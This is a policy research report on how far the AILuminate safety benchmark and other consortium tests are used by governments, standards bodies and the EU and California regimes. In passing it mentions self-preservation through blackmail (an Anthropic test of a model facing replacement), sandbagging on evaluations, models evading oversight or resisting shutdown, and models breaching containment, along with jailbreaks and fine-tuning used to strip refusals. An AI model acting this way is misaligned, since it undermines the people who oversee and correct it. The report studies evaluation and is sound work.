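AIR Bench is the closest match to AILuminate because it also covers many kinds of harm in one test. XSTest measures excessive refusal, which AILuminate does not, so a chatbot that refused everything would fail XSTest.

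The list also includes WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that some developers report results for. UK AISI credits it to a consortium, but that consortium consisted of academics and technical consultants rather than AI companies, so WMDP isn't an industry consortium safety benchmark.

AILuminate's absence probably doesn't reflect a strict selection standard. The section on safeguards alone has 20 tests, including one on whether an AI agent considers animal welfare when it buys tickets for a user.

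AI companies wrote some of the other tests on the list, including Google DeepMind's tests for dangerous capabilities, Meta's CyberSecEval, and an Anthropic test of whether a model will resort to blackmail when its user plans to replace it. Outsiders can therefore run some companies' own tests more easily than the full version of the consortium's shared test.

This is partly because Inspect users need a test's prompts and a way to score the answers, and MLCommons withholds both for the official AILuminate test. But it openly licenses the 1,200 demo prompts, which work with an open-source evaluator, so somebody could build a small version for Inspect. Users could not publish their results under MLCommons's messaging guidelines, though, which would make the test much less useful to an institute that wants to report its findings.

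The list shows what people can run in Inspect, not what UK AISI runs on models before their release. The institute could also apply to MLCommons for an official test. If the model were unreleased, its developer would have to let MLCommons send prompts to it, and might be reluctant to do so.

UK AISI also writes its own benchmarks. In June 2026 it introduced RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. RealityTest is based on how real users ask this question, and it covers five languages in both text and speech. AILuminate, by contrast, has official grades in two languages, only for text, and uses prompts that contractors wrote. An institute with the staff to build such tests has less need for a consortium to build them.

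### A shared format for results

Evaluators can also make their results easier to compare without agreeing on a test. In February 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a multi-institution group that wants to improve how AI evaluations are reported, launched Every Eval Ever, which collects results from developers and outside evaluators in one format.

IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a tool that automatically converts results from Inspect and two other testing toolkits, including Stanford's HELM. Contributors can add the model's answer to each prompt. If two evaluators reported different StrongREJECT scores for the same model, those answers could help others find where the results diverged.

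This project could succeed without increasing the use of AILuminate, because it standardises the records and lets evaluators choose their tests. The database could hold AILuminate grades, since contributors may leave fields blank and so wouldn't need to reveal the hidden prompts. But MLCommons forbids comparisons between AILuminate results and those from other benchmarks, and a common database makes them easy.

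### Guidance from the institutes' international network

UK AISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government institutes that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States. In July 2026 the network published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which advises third-party evaluators who want to run existing tests. It recommends that they begin by surveying public benchmarks, and names Inspect and Singapore's testing tool, Moonshot, as software with many benchmarks already installed. Its section on choosing tests doesn't mention AILuminate.

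This omission is only weak evidence about the institutes' opinion of AILuminate. The network's advice mainly covers tests of what models can do. The network excluded safeguard testing, which it defines to include automated tests of whether a model refuses a request, but said it might cover the excluded areas in later publications. AILuminate mostly measures whether a chatbot avoids giving harmful answers, so it falls largely outside this advice.

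The network's checks for choosing a benchmark still help show how an institute would judge AILuminate. AILuminate's hidden prompts count in its favour, because NAAIMES notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that a model has trained on them.

The same secrecy hinders two other checks. The network advises evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible, and to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. An institute could examine AILuminate's practice prompts, but it couldn't see the official ones or find out which answers had failed. It would have to trust MLCommons' own checks of its evaluator.

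The network also warns against saturated tests, on which the best models score too similarly to tell apart. In the first AILuminate round, more than half the systems received the same grade, so an institute would need the underlying percentages to rank them.

Finally, the network suggests checking whether others have reported results on the same benchmark, since these help put a new score in context. MLCommons has so far published few AILuminate grades for named systems, and most of those are for models from 2024, so an institute that tested a 2026 model would have little to compare it with.

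### Tests and guidance from the US government

The network based much of its advice on a draft from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had a different name at the time. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). MLCommons acknowledges that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework doesn't mention AILuminate.

CAISI released the draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and asked for comments by 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it covers setting objectives, selecting and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. The advice is voluntary and mainly for technical staff, though NIST also invited comments from business managers and purchasing specialists.

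NIST didn't name any benchmark in this announcement. Its emphasis on method could still help MLCommons, because buyers who learn to ask about hidden prompts and evaluator errors may value a test whose developers take both seriously. But evaluators could follow good practice with any test, including one they wrote themselves.

In a companion document, AI 800-3, NIST looked at how to measure the uncertainty in benchmark scores. It used results from 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, which test knowledge and reasoning rather than safety. It found that generalised linear mixed models, statistical methods that can account for differences between test questions, often measure the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

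AILuminate could benefit from this kind of analysis. Suppose a chatbot gives 168 violating responses to 12,000 prompts, or 1.4%, and the reference rate is 1%. It would be graded Good, because Fair starts at 1.5%. If the prompts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.2% to 1.6%, so another set of similar prompts could easily earn it a Fair. Groups of closely related prompts would widen the interval, and this calculation assumes that the evaluator never makes mistakes.

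On 27 July 2026, NIST also announced AITE, its own program for testing models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. AILuminate also relies on hidden tests, but the two programs cover different subjects. NIST is starting with models that process images and text, and will test them on quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. It plans to add natural language processing later.

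ARIA, an older NIST program, relies more on people. GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that ARIA's metrics combine expert annotation with feedback from human testers. NIST wants to know how AI systems perform in varied real-world conditions. AILuminate can't show this because it uses single prompts and an automatic evaluator.

The US government has therefore chosen to build its own tests or, for DualChem, to work with a single company. Neither AITE nor ARIA competes directly with AILuminate yet, because neither grades chatbots on the same hazards. But if AITE's later language tests included safety, US officials would have a hidden safety test that they control.

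### Singapore's part in AILuminate

Singapore's government comes closest to official involvement in AILuminate, through the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The foundation signed a memorandum of intent with MLCommons on 29 May 2024. Under the memorandum, both organisations would contribute to the safety benchmarks and promote them worldwide, according to the foundation's *Collaboration with MLCommons*.

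The AI Verify Foundation also makes Project Moonshot, the testing tool that the institutes' network mentions. The foundation describes it as an open-source toolkit that combines benchmarks with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A company can use Moonshot to test its own application before and after launch.

AI Verify Foundation says Moonshot users can run version 0.5 of the MLCommons safety benchmark. That version is the 2024 proof of concept, and companies can't convert its results into current grades because MLCommons has since changed the prompts, hazards and evaluator.

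Moonshot still gives the consortium's work an official route to evaluators. Someone who followed the network's advice and opened Moonshot could find an MLCommons test there, but would not find one through the Inspect list. Offering the test is different from relying on it, as IMDA would if, for example, it chose a chatbot for public services because of its score.

AILuminate is not a government test, even in Singapore. MLCommons controls the official test, and the foundation's agreement doesn't oblige any Singaporean company or agency to obtain one. But because of who owns the foundation, its work on AILuminate is stronger evidence of official interest than a company's membership of the working group would be.

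In an article on evaluation standards, MLCommons cites as a comparison the New Car Assessment Program, which rates the safety of cars with up to five stars. The article reports that the share of vehicles with five stars in one large market rose from almost nothing to over 86% within several decades. A federal road-safety agency runs the American version of the program. AILuminate has no comparable public authority behind it, so the history of car ratings supports a government scheme more than it predicts what MLCommons can achieve by itself.

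### A proposed international standard for AI testing

In April 2026, two Singapore government agencies, IMDA and EnterpriseSG, promoted a proposed international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, as a subcommittee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC met in Singapore. Their announcement, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), says the proposal would standardise methods for benchmarking and red teaming so that others could reproduce and compare the results.

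The agencies said the proposal built on IMDA's earlier work, including its AI Verify Toolkit and a starter kit for testing applications that use language models. They did not mention AILuminate or MLCommons, even though an IMDA subsidiary had been working with MLCommons for almost two years. The omission may mean little, because the announcement was about Singapore's own contributions.

The project is older than the announcement suggests. A June 2025 final draft of another standard in the same series, ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), already listed part 8. It described part 8 as covering generative AI systems that take text prompts and answer in text, the kind AILuminate grades.

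MLCommons is helping to write part 8, whose purpose it describes as defining what makes a benchmark useful. It argues that its experience with MLPerf and AILuminate qualifies it to contribute. Its involvement gives the committee access to people who have built a large safety test, but also lets MLCommons influence the criteria others may use to judge its own product. The committee includes delegations from many countries, which should limit that influence.

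A finished standard would not necessarily increase the use of AILuminate. For example, it might require testers to document how they chose their prompts and checked their evaluator. MLCommons could meet that requirement, but so could a developer with a well-documented in-house evaluation. The requirement would help AILuminate most if in-house tests often failed to meet it.

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST, quotes the agency's view that relatively few of the committee's projects have focused on measurement. Companies seeking an ISO certificate for AI have therefore had more guidance on organising their work than on measuring a model's behaviour.

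### Do two ISO standards cite AILuminate?

MLCommons reports that two other documents in the series, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing methods. It is also contributing to ISO/IEC 42003, which will explain how to put the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 into practice.

| Document | Subject | Stage | MLCommons' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Applying software-testing standards to AI systems | Published in November 2025 | Cites MLCommons benchmarks |
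| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verifying and validating AI systems | At the publication stage | Cites MLCommons benchmarks |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Benchmarking and red teaming generative AI | In development | MLCommons is contributing |
| ISO/IEC 42003 | Implementing ISO/IEC 42001 | In development | MLCommons is contributing |

MLCommons doesn't specify which of its benchmarks the two standards cite. Its best-known benchmark, MLPerf, measures speed, and a standard could cite it as a good example of consistent testing without mentioning AILuminate.

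One might expect MLCommons to name AILuminate if an international standard cited it, since that would be a notable success for a young safety benchmark. Later in the same article, MLCommons names both MLPerf and AILuminate when describing its work on part 8. But the article is about the whole organisation, so the general phrase "MLCommons benchmarks" may have been a matter of style.

The dates slightly favour MLPerf. Voting on the final draft of 42119-2 began on 9 June 2025, six months after the release of AILuminate version 1.0, while MLPerf had existed since 2018. The drafters would have had far more time to learn about MLPerf, though they could have cited the 2024 proof of concept or added AILuminate late.

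Readers can't easily check the claim. The free preview of the final draft includes the table of contents and introduction but not the bibliography, and ISO/IEC charges 159 Swiss francs for the published version. MLCommons could resolve the question by quoting the two passages.

For now, the claim supports saying that ISO has cited MLCommons, but not that it has cited AILuminate. If the passages name AILuminate, the benchmark would reach the "cited" level of adoption. It would still not be required, because MLCommons describes its benchmarks as examples and ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

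MLCommons also argues that standards that refer to open benchmarks help small companies, since a start-up can then use the same tests as a large company without paying licence fees or depending on proprietary methods. AILuminate only partly fits this argument, because a start-up can use the demo prompts freely but needs MLCommons' private evaluator to get a grade it can publish.

### India, South Korea, Japan and China

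MLCommons modelled its partnership with NASSCOM in India on the one in Singapore. It said the partnership would help meet South Asia's need for benchmarks that the region's experts and policymakers trust. However, NASSCOM is a trade association, while the Singapore partner is part of a government agency. Even a finished Hindi test would show at most that Indian industry had adopted it, until an Indian public body relied on its results or named it in official guidance.

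South Korea's connection is weaker. MLCommons lists the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards organisation, among those whose people have worked with its AI Risk and Reliability group. This suggests that Korean standards specialists know about AILuminate, but not that they use it. As of 6 May 2026, the list included no Japanese government body.

Japan and South Korea belong to the institutes' network, so their officials helped produce advice that directs evaluators to Inspect and Moonshot. AILuminate would also be hard for them to use, because MLCommons offers no test in Japanese or Korean. An institute in Seoul that wanted to check a chatbot for Korean users would learn little from the chatbot's English grade.

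China is outside the network and has its own consortium benchmark, the AI Safety Benchmark, run by an industry alliance with ties to the state. Chinese officials who want a shared test can use it instead of AILuminate. They also have reason to be cautious about the Chinese version of AILuminate, because it is still in development and the systems graded on it are unnamed.

The ISO committee may be the best place for the two consortia's methods to converge. IMDA and EnterpriseSG expected experts from China, the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea at the April meeting. If these experts agreed on how a benchmark should report its prompts, scoring and uncertainty, outsiders could more easily compare the Chinese test with AILuminate, even if no government switched from one to the other.

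### Weaker signs of official interest

NASA and three US national laboratories (Argonne, Berkeley and Lawrence Livermore) have also taken part in the consortium's work, alongside companies and universities, according to MLCommons. They give the working group technical expertise from outside the AI industry. Their participation doesn't commit the US government to the benchmark, since a laboratory may join to learn about testing or because one of its researchers is interested.

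UK AISI and NIST, the organisations that would matter most, are not on that list. Both institutes chose other tests, which is consistent with their absence from the group that designs AILuminate. Staff from either institute may have given advice informally.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, includes AILuminate in its online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* explains the hazards, the evaluator and the five grades. A company or official looking for a safety test could find AILuminate there.

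The OECD states that neither it nor its member countries have vetted or endorsed the tools in its catalogue, which also lists *Project Moonshot*. The AILuminate listing therefore doesn't count as a citation in official guidance. The entry includes an invitation for users to describe how they have used the benchmark, but it contains no use cases.

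## Do the EU Code of Practice and other AI laws call for shared benchmarks?

Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice commit to evaluating their most advanced models, but they choose which tests to use. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), dated 10 July 2025, doesn't name AILuminate, MLCommons or any other benchmark or industry consortium. It does cite a report by RAND, a US research organisation, as an example of security guidance, and it mentions the international network of government AI institutes as a possible source of information about risks.

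### Benchmarks in the AI Act

The Code is voluntary, but the EU AI Act is binding. Companies can use this chapter of the Code to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this group under the Act if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators judge with technical tools that include "indicators and benchmarks". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) has such capabilities. The European Commission's *Recital 111* adds that the benchmarks should strongly predict a model's capabilities and systemic risk.

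AILuminate would be a poor predictor of either, because a highly capable model can earn a good grade by refusing harmful requests.

The Commission can also add a model to the group by its own decision, using the criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII*. These include benchmark results, but again as a measure of what the model can do.

Article 55 comes closest to calling for shared tests. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. A shared benchmark would fit this description, but so might a standard procedure that each company applies to its own prompts.

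Under the same article, companies may rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Companies that follow this kind of technical standard are legally presumed to comply. If the standard specified a shared test, companies would have a strong reason to run it, although following the standard would remain optional.

Article 15 covers a different group, high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't oblige any developer to run one. AILuminate would also be of limited use here, because its raters ignore whether advice is accurate.

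### What signatories must test

Signatories must always assess four systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations for each one they identify. Samwald and colleagues list benchmarks as one possible method, alongside question-and-answer sets, red teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing to find behaviour that nobody expected, which a fixed set of prompts can't do.

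One signatory might study whether novices with access to its model do better at a laboratory exercise, while another might run a virology benchmark. Both could meet the requirement if they did the work rigorously, although nobody could compare the results. A signatory would break its commitment if it skipped evaluation altogether, but not if it did careful tests and refused to run AILuminate.

The Code's definitions also limit what a consortium gains from wide adoption of its benchmark. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available, while "state of the art" means research and technology that go beyond best practice. If every large developer ran AILuminate, it might become best practice, but a signatory that ran only AILuminate could still fall short of the state of the art.

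The evaluations that signatories run before a release must also meet three standards of rigour:

- *Internal validity*: the result is accurate within the test. AILuminate does fairly well here, with its large sample and hidden prompts.
- *External validity*: the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. AILuminate is weaker here, since contractors wrote its prompts.
- *Reproducibility*: others can get consistent results. Signatories can show this by securely giving test data and code to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. MLCommons could do the same without publishing its hidden prompts.

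AILuminate is weakest on elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Signatories must at least match the skill of the attackers they are worried about and guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. AILuminate's simulated users don't adapt to the model, and MLCommons can't see the model's reasoning.

The Code of Practice says that signatories recognise the efficiency of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. It also lists eleven examples of how to monitor a model after release, including community-driven evaluations and public leaderboards, which are the closest it comes to describing a consortium benchmark. Signatories must take the examples into account, but they don't have to use every one.

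### What counts as an independent evaluator

Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier model or the signatory searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

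Outside evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models and good information security. They must also get adequate access, which can include the model's chain of thought and a version with as few safeguards as possible. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. METR had 10 with Claude Opus 5.5.

An official AILuminate run involves no such access, so it would probably not meet this requirement alone, but it could be part of a larger outside evaluation.

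MLCommons might also have to show that it is independent, meaning that it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. It has many members, so it may not depend on any single AI company's money, but several developers that would need an evaluator have staff in its working group. The Code doesn't specify how much involvement would make an evaluator dependent.

The AI Office is working on a way to decide such cases. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The experts suggested clarifications, including how to score financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Office published its replies in October and said its views could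 still change.

### How benchmark scores can reduce a company's duties

Benchmarks matter most in the Code's rules for "similarly safe or safer" models. These rules let a signatory compare a new model with a safe reference model, usually one of its own that has already been through the full process. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that releases a large and a smaller model together. If the company shows that the large model is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller one, it may not have to repeat all the work.

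The new model must meet three conditions for each risk. The signatory must not foresee a materially different way for the harm to occur, and must not know of any difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on all relevant, light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Lower scores are better because most such benchmarks measure dangerous capabilities.

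A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory can also skip the safety report updates otherwise required every six months for its most capable models.

AILuminate's raw score would work for this comparison because a lower percentage of violating responses is better, but its grade would be too coarse. With a reference rate of 1%, an older model at 0.6% and a newer one at 1.4% would both be graded Good, although the newer one gives violating responses more than twice as often. A signatory would need the percentages for both models, tested on the same version of the benchmark.

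Signatories decide which benchmarks are relevant, which gives them some room to choose favourable ones. They must report every evaluation result that helps explain a model's systemic risks, so hiding a bad score would break the rules. But a company that expected its new model to do worse on a benchmark could skip that benchmark, as long as it could defend its other choices as state of the art. The AI Office could make this harder by naming a few benchmarks that every signatory must include in the comparison.

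### Using an AILuminate grade as evidence

Only one of AILuminate's twelve hazard categories closely matches a systemic risk that signatories must always assess.

| Systemic risk in the Code | Closest AILuminate hazard | What the grade leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Indiscriminate weapons | How much the model could help someone who got past its refusals |
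| Loss of control | None | Whether the model evades oversight or resists being shut down |
| Cyber offence | Non-violent crimes, in part | Whether the model can find vulnerabilities and carry out an attack |
| Harmful manipulation | None; specialised advice includes electoral questions | Whether the model can change people's beliefs, especially over a long conversation |

Most of the other hazards resemble examples on a broader list that signatories must draw on when they look for further risks. Suicide and self-harm, for instance, fits under public mental health, and the list also includes privacy, child sexual abuse material, and violent or hateful content. But a risk on this list counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market.

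A signatory could argue that hateful messages don't meet this test, because a small open-weight model can write them too. If the AI Office accepted such arguments, most of what AILuminate measures would fall outside the Code's evaluation duties. The AI Office might answer that a popular chatbot's reach makes the risk different, since reach is one of the factors signatories consider.

A signatory that wants to use AILuminate wherever it can before releasing a chatbot model could start with the practice test during development. Signatories must run lighter evaluations at points they set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. These evaluations don't have to meet the stricter standards for rigour, so a quick automated test suits them well.

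Before release, the signatory must assess each systemic risk in full. An official grade could support the narrow claim that the chatbot rarely gives a violating answer when someone asks a plain question about weapons in a single prompt. The signatory should use the grade for the weapons category, because the overall grade could be misleading. A chatbot that gave 120 violating responses to 12,000 prompts would be graded Good overall against a 1% reference, even if all 120 were responses to the 1,000 weapons prompts, a failure rate of 12% in that category.

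Even the weapons grade covers only part of the risk. Signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but AILuminate counts each violating response equally. A small model's vague and mistaken recipe for a nerve agent and a frontier model's workable one each count as one violation, so two systems could have the same grade and pose very different dangers.

The signatory must also check that its safeguards withstand attacks, including jailbreaks and fine-tuning, where an attacker retrains a model to remove its refusals. MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark could provide some evidence, but only on widely known, single-turn jailbreaks. Neither benchmark tests fine-tuning.

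The signatory must then explain the result in a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The report must describe how the test worked and how the answers were scored, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A developer can't provide these samples from an official AILuminate run because it never receives a log of prompts and answers. MLCommons would have to supply them, perhaps directly to the AI Office so that the developer didn't see them.

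The signatory could submit samples from a practice run instead. MLCommons forbids publishing practice results, but a confidential report to a regulator may not count as publication. If MLCommons clarified this, its test would be easier to use under the Code.

The grade would also need regular renewal. Signatories must normally update the Model Report at least every six months if the model is among their most capable on the market. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. A company that relied on AILuminate would therefore need MLCommons to test new versions much faster than it has published grades so far.

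AILuminate could save a signatory some work on routine testing and add outside evidence about refusals, but it could not replace the signatory's own tests for any of the four risks.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. That deadline applies to all the models on AILuminate's English launch list, which date from 2024, though many may not be advanced enough to count as posing systemic risk.

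On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A separate set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

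The Commission confirmed the requests for information on 1 September but wouldn't say who had received them, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said there was a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they hadn't tested enough. Providers with inadequate safeguards face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

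The questions have focused more on incidents than on test scores. The Commission's scientific panel, made up of independent experts appointed in June, contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. An AILuminate grade would not have answered any of these questions.

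EU bodies are also starting to test models themselves. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German outlet Heise, reported in September that the Commission was building secure test environments so that it wouldn't have to rely only on what providers told it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra that month, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. ENISA got access to Astra about a week after its launch, but waited five months for Mythos 5 after Anthropic's first announcement.

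These tests could lead to a common European standard for comparing models if the Commission ran the same tasks on every company's models. They could also reduce demand for a consortium's help, as might US agencies' right to test what they buy. The Commission has not committed to either course in these announcements.

The AI Office's guidance so far deals mostly with who evaluates models and what access they get. The office plans a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* raises questions about evaluators' qualifications, their access to internal-only models and incident records, and the grounds on which a company could redact their findings.

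The AI Office also told signatories in July that, as part of their duty to monitor models after release, they could analyse how people use a model and include the findings in their risk assessment, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, an article in a German digital magazine. But each company would hold its own usage data, so outsiders couldn't compare the data across companies.

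The scientific panel is the most likely place for work on common tests to begin. On 23 November 2026, it discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations, along with cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. It had not yet settled the scope, and the Commission's account of the meeting doesn't name a benchmark.

### Two approaches in California

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies mainly on developers' own frameworks. Large developers of frontier models must publish a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The document must also cover how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and how they use third parties to assess risks.

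The phrase about industry consensus would allow developers to use consortium benchmarks. A developer could state in its published framework that it runs AILuminate because the industry helped build it, and would then have to follow that framework. But the developer would be choosing to make this commitment, and a competitor could choose another test. AILuminate would also cover little of what the law defines as catastrophic risk, which involves mass casualties or very large financial losses.

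SB 813 would give private assessors a much larger role. As introduced by state senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, the bill would have the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would give developers with a certificate some protection in lawsuits. An approved organisation could require every developer seeking its certificate to test its model on a consortium benchmark.

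This would be a quick way to make a benchmark matter without writing it into law. But developers might choose the certifier with the easiest requirements. If one certifier required a "Very Good" grade on AILuminate and another accepted an in-house evaluation, the stricter one could lose most of its customers. The attorney general could limit this competition by setting a minimum test for all certifiers.

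### Should a law name a benchmark?

Lawmakers have good reason not to name a particular benchmark in a statute, because tests go out of date quickly. MLCommons went from version 0.5 of its safety benchmark to at least version 1.4 in about two years. If a 2024 law had required version 0.5, companies might still be taking a test that MLCommons had replaced.

A legal requirement would also give developers more reason to game the test. Today, a good AILuminate grade mainly helps a company's reputation. If a model needed a good grade to be sold in the EU, companies would have far more to gain from training on prompts that resemble the practice set. Keeping the official prompts hidden makes this harder but can't prevent it, because MLCommons designs the practice and official sets to be alike.

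Companies that the law is supposed to regulate help MLCommons' working group set its rules, so naming AILuminate would also give them some influence over what counts as compliance. It would put the makers of rival benchmarks at a disadvantage. Samwald and colleagues also want signatories to be free to invent better methods, and a compulsory test could take staff and money away from that work.

When the law doesn't specify a test, the developer chooses one. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that EU rules give providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks. Providers' methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so their results are difficult to compare.

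This makes it harder for the AI Office to judge whether a company has assessed a risk adequately. Officials can demand more information or run their own evaluation, but buyers and independent researchers usually see only what companies publish. Signatories need only publish summaries of their Model Reports, with sensitive material removed.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the strongest objections are to fixing one version of a test in a statute. The AI Office could name a common test in guidance and replace it when it stopped being useful. Article 51 of the AI Act already allows something similar for classifying models, since the Commission can supplement the benchmarks and indicators as technology changes without asking lawmakers to amend the Act.

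A common test could also be a minimum that every signatory runs and reports in the same format, alongside whatever tests suit its own model. Companies could still train for the common test, but if a model did well on it and much worse on other tests, the AI Office would have a warning that something was wrong. The common test would take little time and money compared with the evaluations that signatories already have to run.

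A weaker option is to mention a benchmark as an example, as Samwald and colleagues did with the RAND report. This would raise AILuminate to the "cited" level of adoption without requiring anyone to use it. Developers might still run it more often, since an officially recognised method is easier to defend to a regulator.

AILuminate would be an odd first choice for a compulsory EU test, though, because it covers so little of the four systemic risks. A shared test of how much models help with biological weapons or cyberattacks would be more useful for the comparisons GovAI wants. A consortium could build one, but it would have to keep the contents secret, both for security and to prevent cheating, and might need government experts to write and check the questions.

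## What explains how far consortium benchmarks have been taken up?

AILuminate's low uptake has at least five possible explanations. The benchmark may cover the wrong risks, its grades may carry too little information, or new models may arrive too quickly. Developers may also gain too little from a good grade, or they may be waiting for an authority to recognise one. Each explanation would lead to a different pattern of use, so the evidence can partly separate them.

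### Chat answers and release decisions

Developers may ignore AILuminate because it tests single chat answers, which have little to do with their hardest decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic decided how to release their latest models mainly by looking at cyberattacks, weapons and automated AI research. But both companies still test for harmful answers. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks to do so, and Anthropic publishes its own results on many of the same hazards as AILuminate. The benchmark's scope explains why a company wouldn't base a release on an AILuminate grade, but not why the company would publish in-house results and leave out AILuminate's.

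AILuminate's limits are common among safety benchmarks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 tested only known risks that the designers had defined in advance, and 166 used pass-or-fail rates as their main or only measure. These limits can't explain why a developer would choose another benchmark over AILuminate, because the other benchmark probably has them too.

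Scope matters more to companies that build agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One was AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On a scale where 1 is safest, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.89, GPT-4o 0.47 and GPT-4o mini 0.31. MLCommons had graded all three Good for chat, though it may have tested slightly different versions. Those grades would not have helped anyone choose between the three for an agent. The small Llama model may have scored well partly because it wasn't capable enough to finish the tasks.

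Chat test results can still give some indication of how models behave as agents. Wang and colleagues found that models that did well on AgentHarm, an agent test, also tended to resist StrongREJECT prompts disguised with jailbreaks. The rank correlation was 0.72 after they adjusted for general knowledge, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the models in the same order. With only 19 models, the plausible range was 0.17 to 0.97.

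An agent benchmark from MLCommons would not automatically solve the problem of scope, because existing agent tests give conflicting results. Llama 3.1 8B came first of 18 models on AgentHarm but last at recognising harmless sessions in R-Judge, which tests how well a model judges recordings of agents at work. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also found that the choice of benchmark can produce contradictory rankings. Of the 40 benchmarks it analysed, 24 measured only safety, so an agent that did nothing might pass them. A consortium could help companies settle on one test and one way of scoring it.

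### What a grade adds

A second possible reason to skip AILuminate is that its grades may not separate current models. More than half of the first 15 systems received the same grade. If the newest models are all much safer than the small reference models, they will cluster near the top of the scale, and buyers will learn little from another Very Good. MLCommons has named too few recent models to show whether this has happened. No system reached Excellent in the first round, so there was still room at the top.

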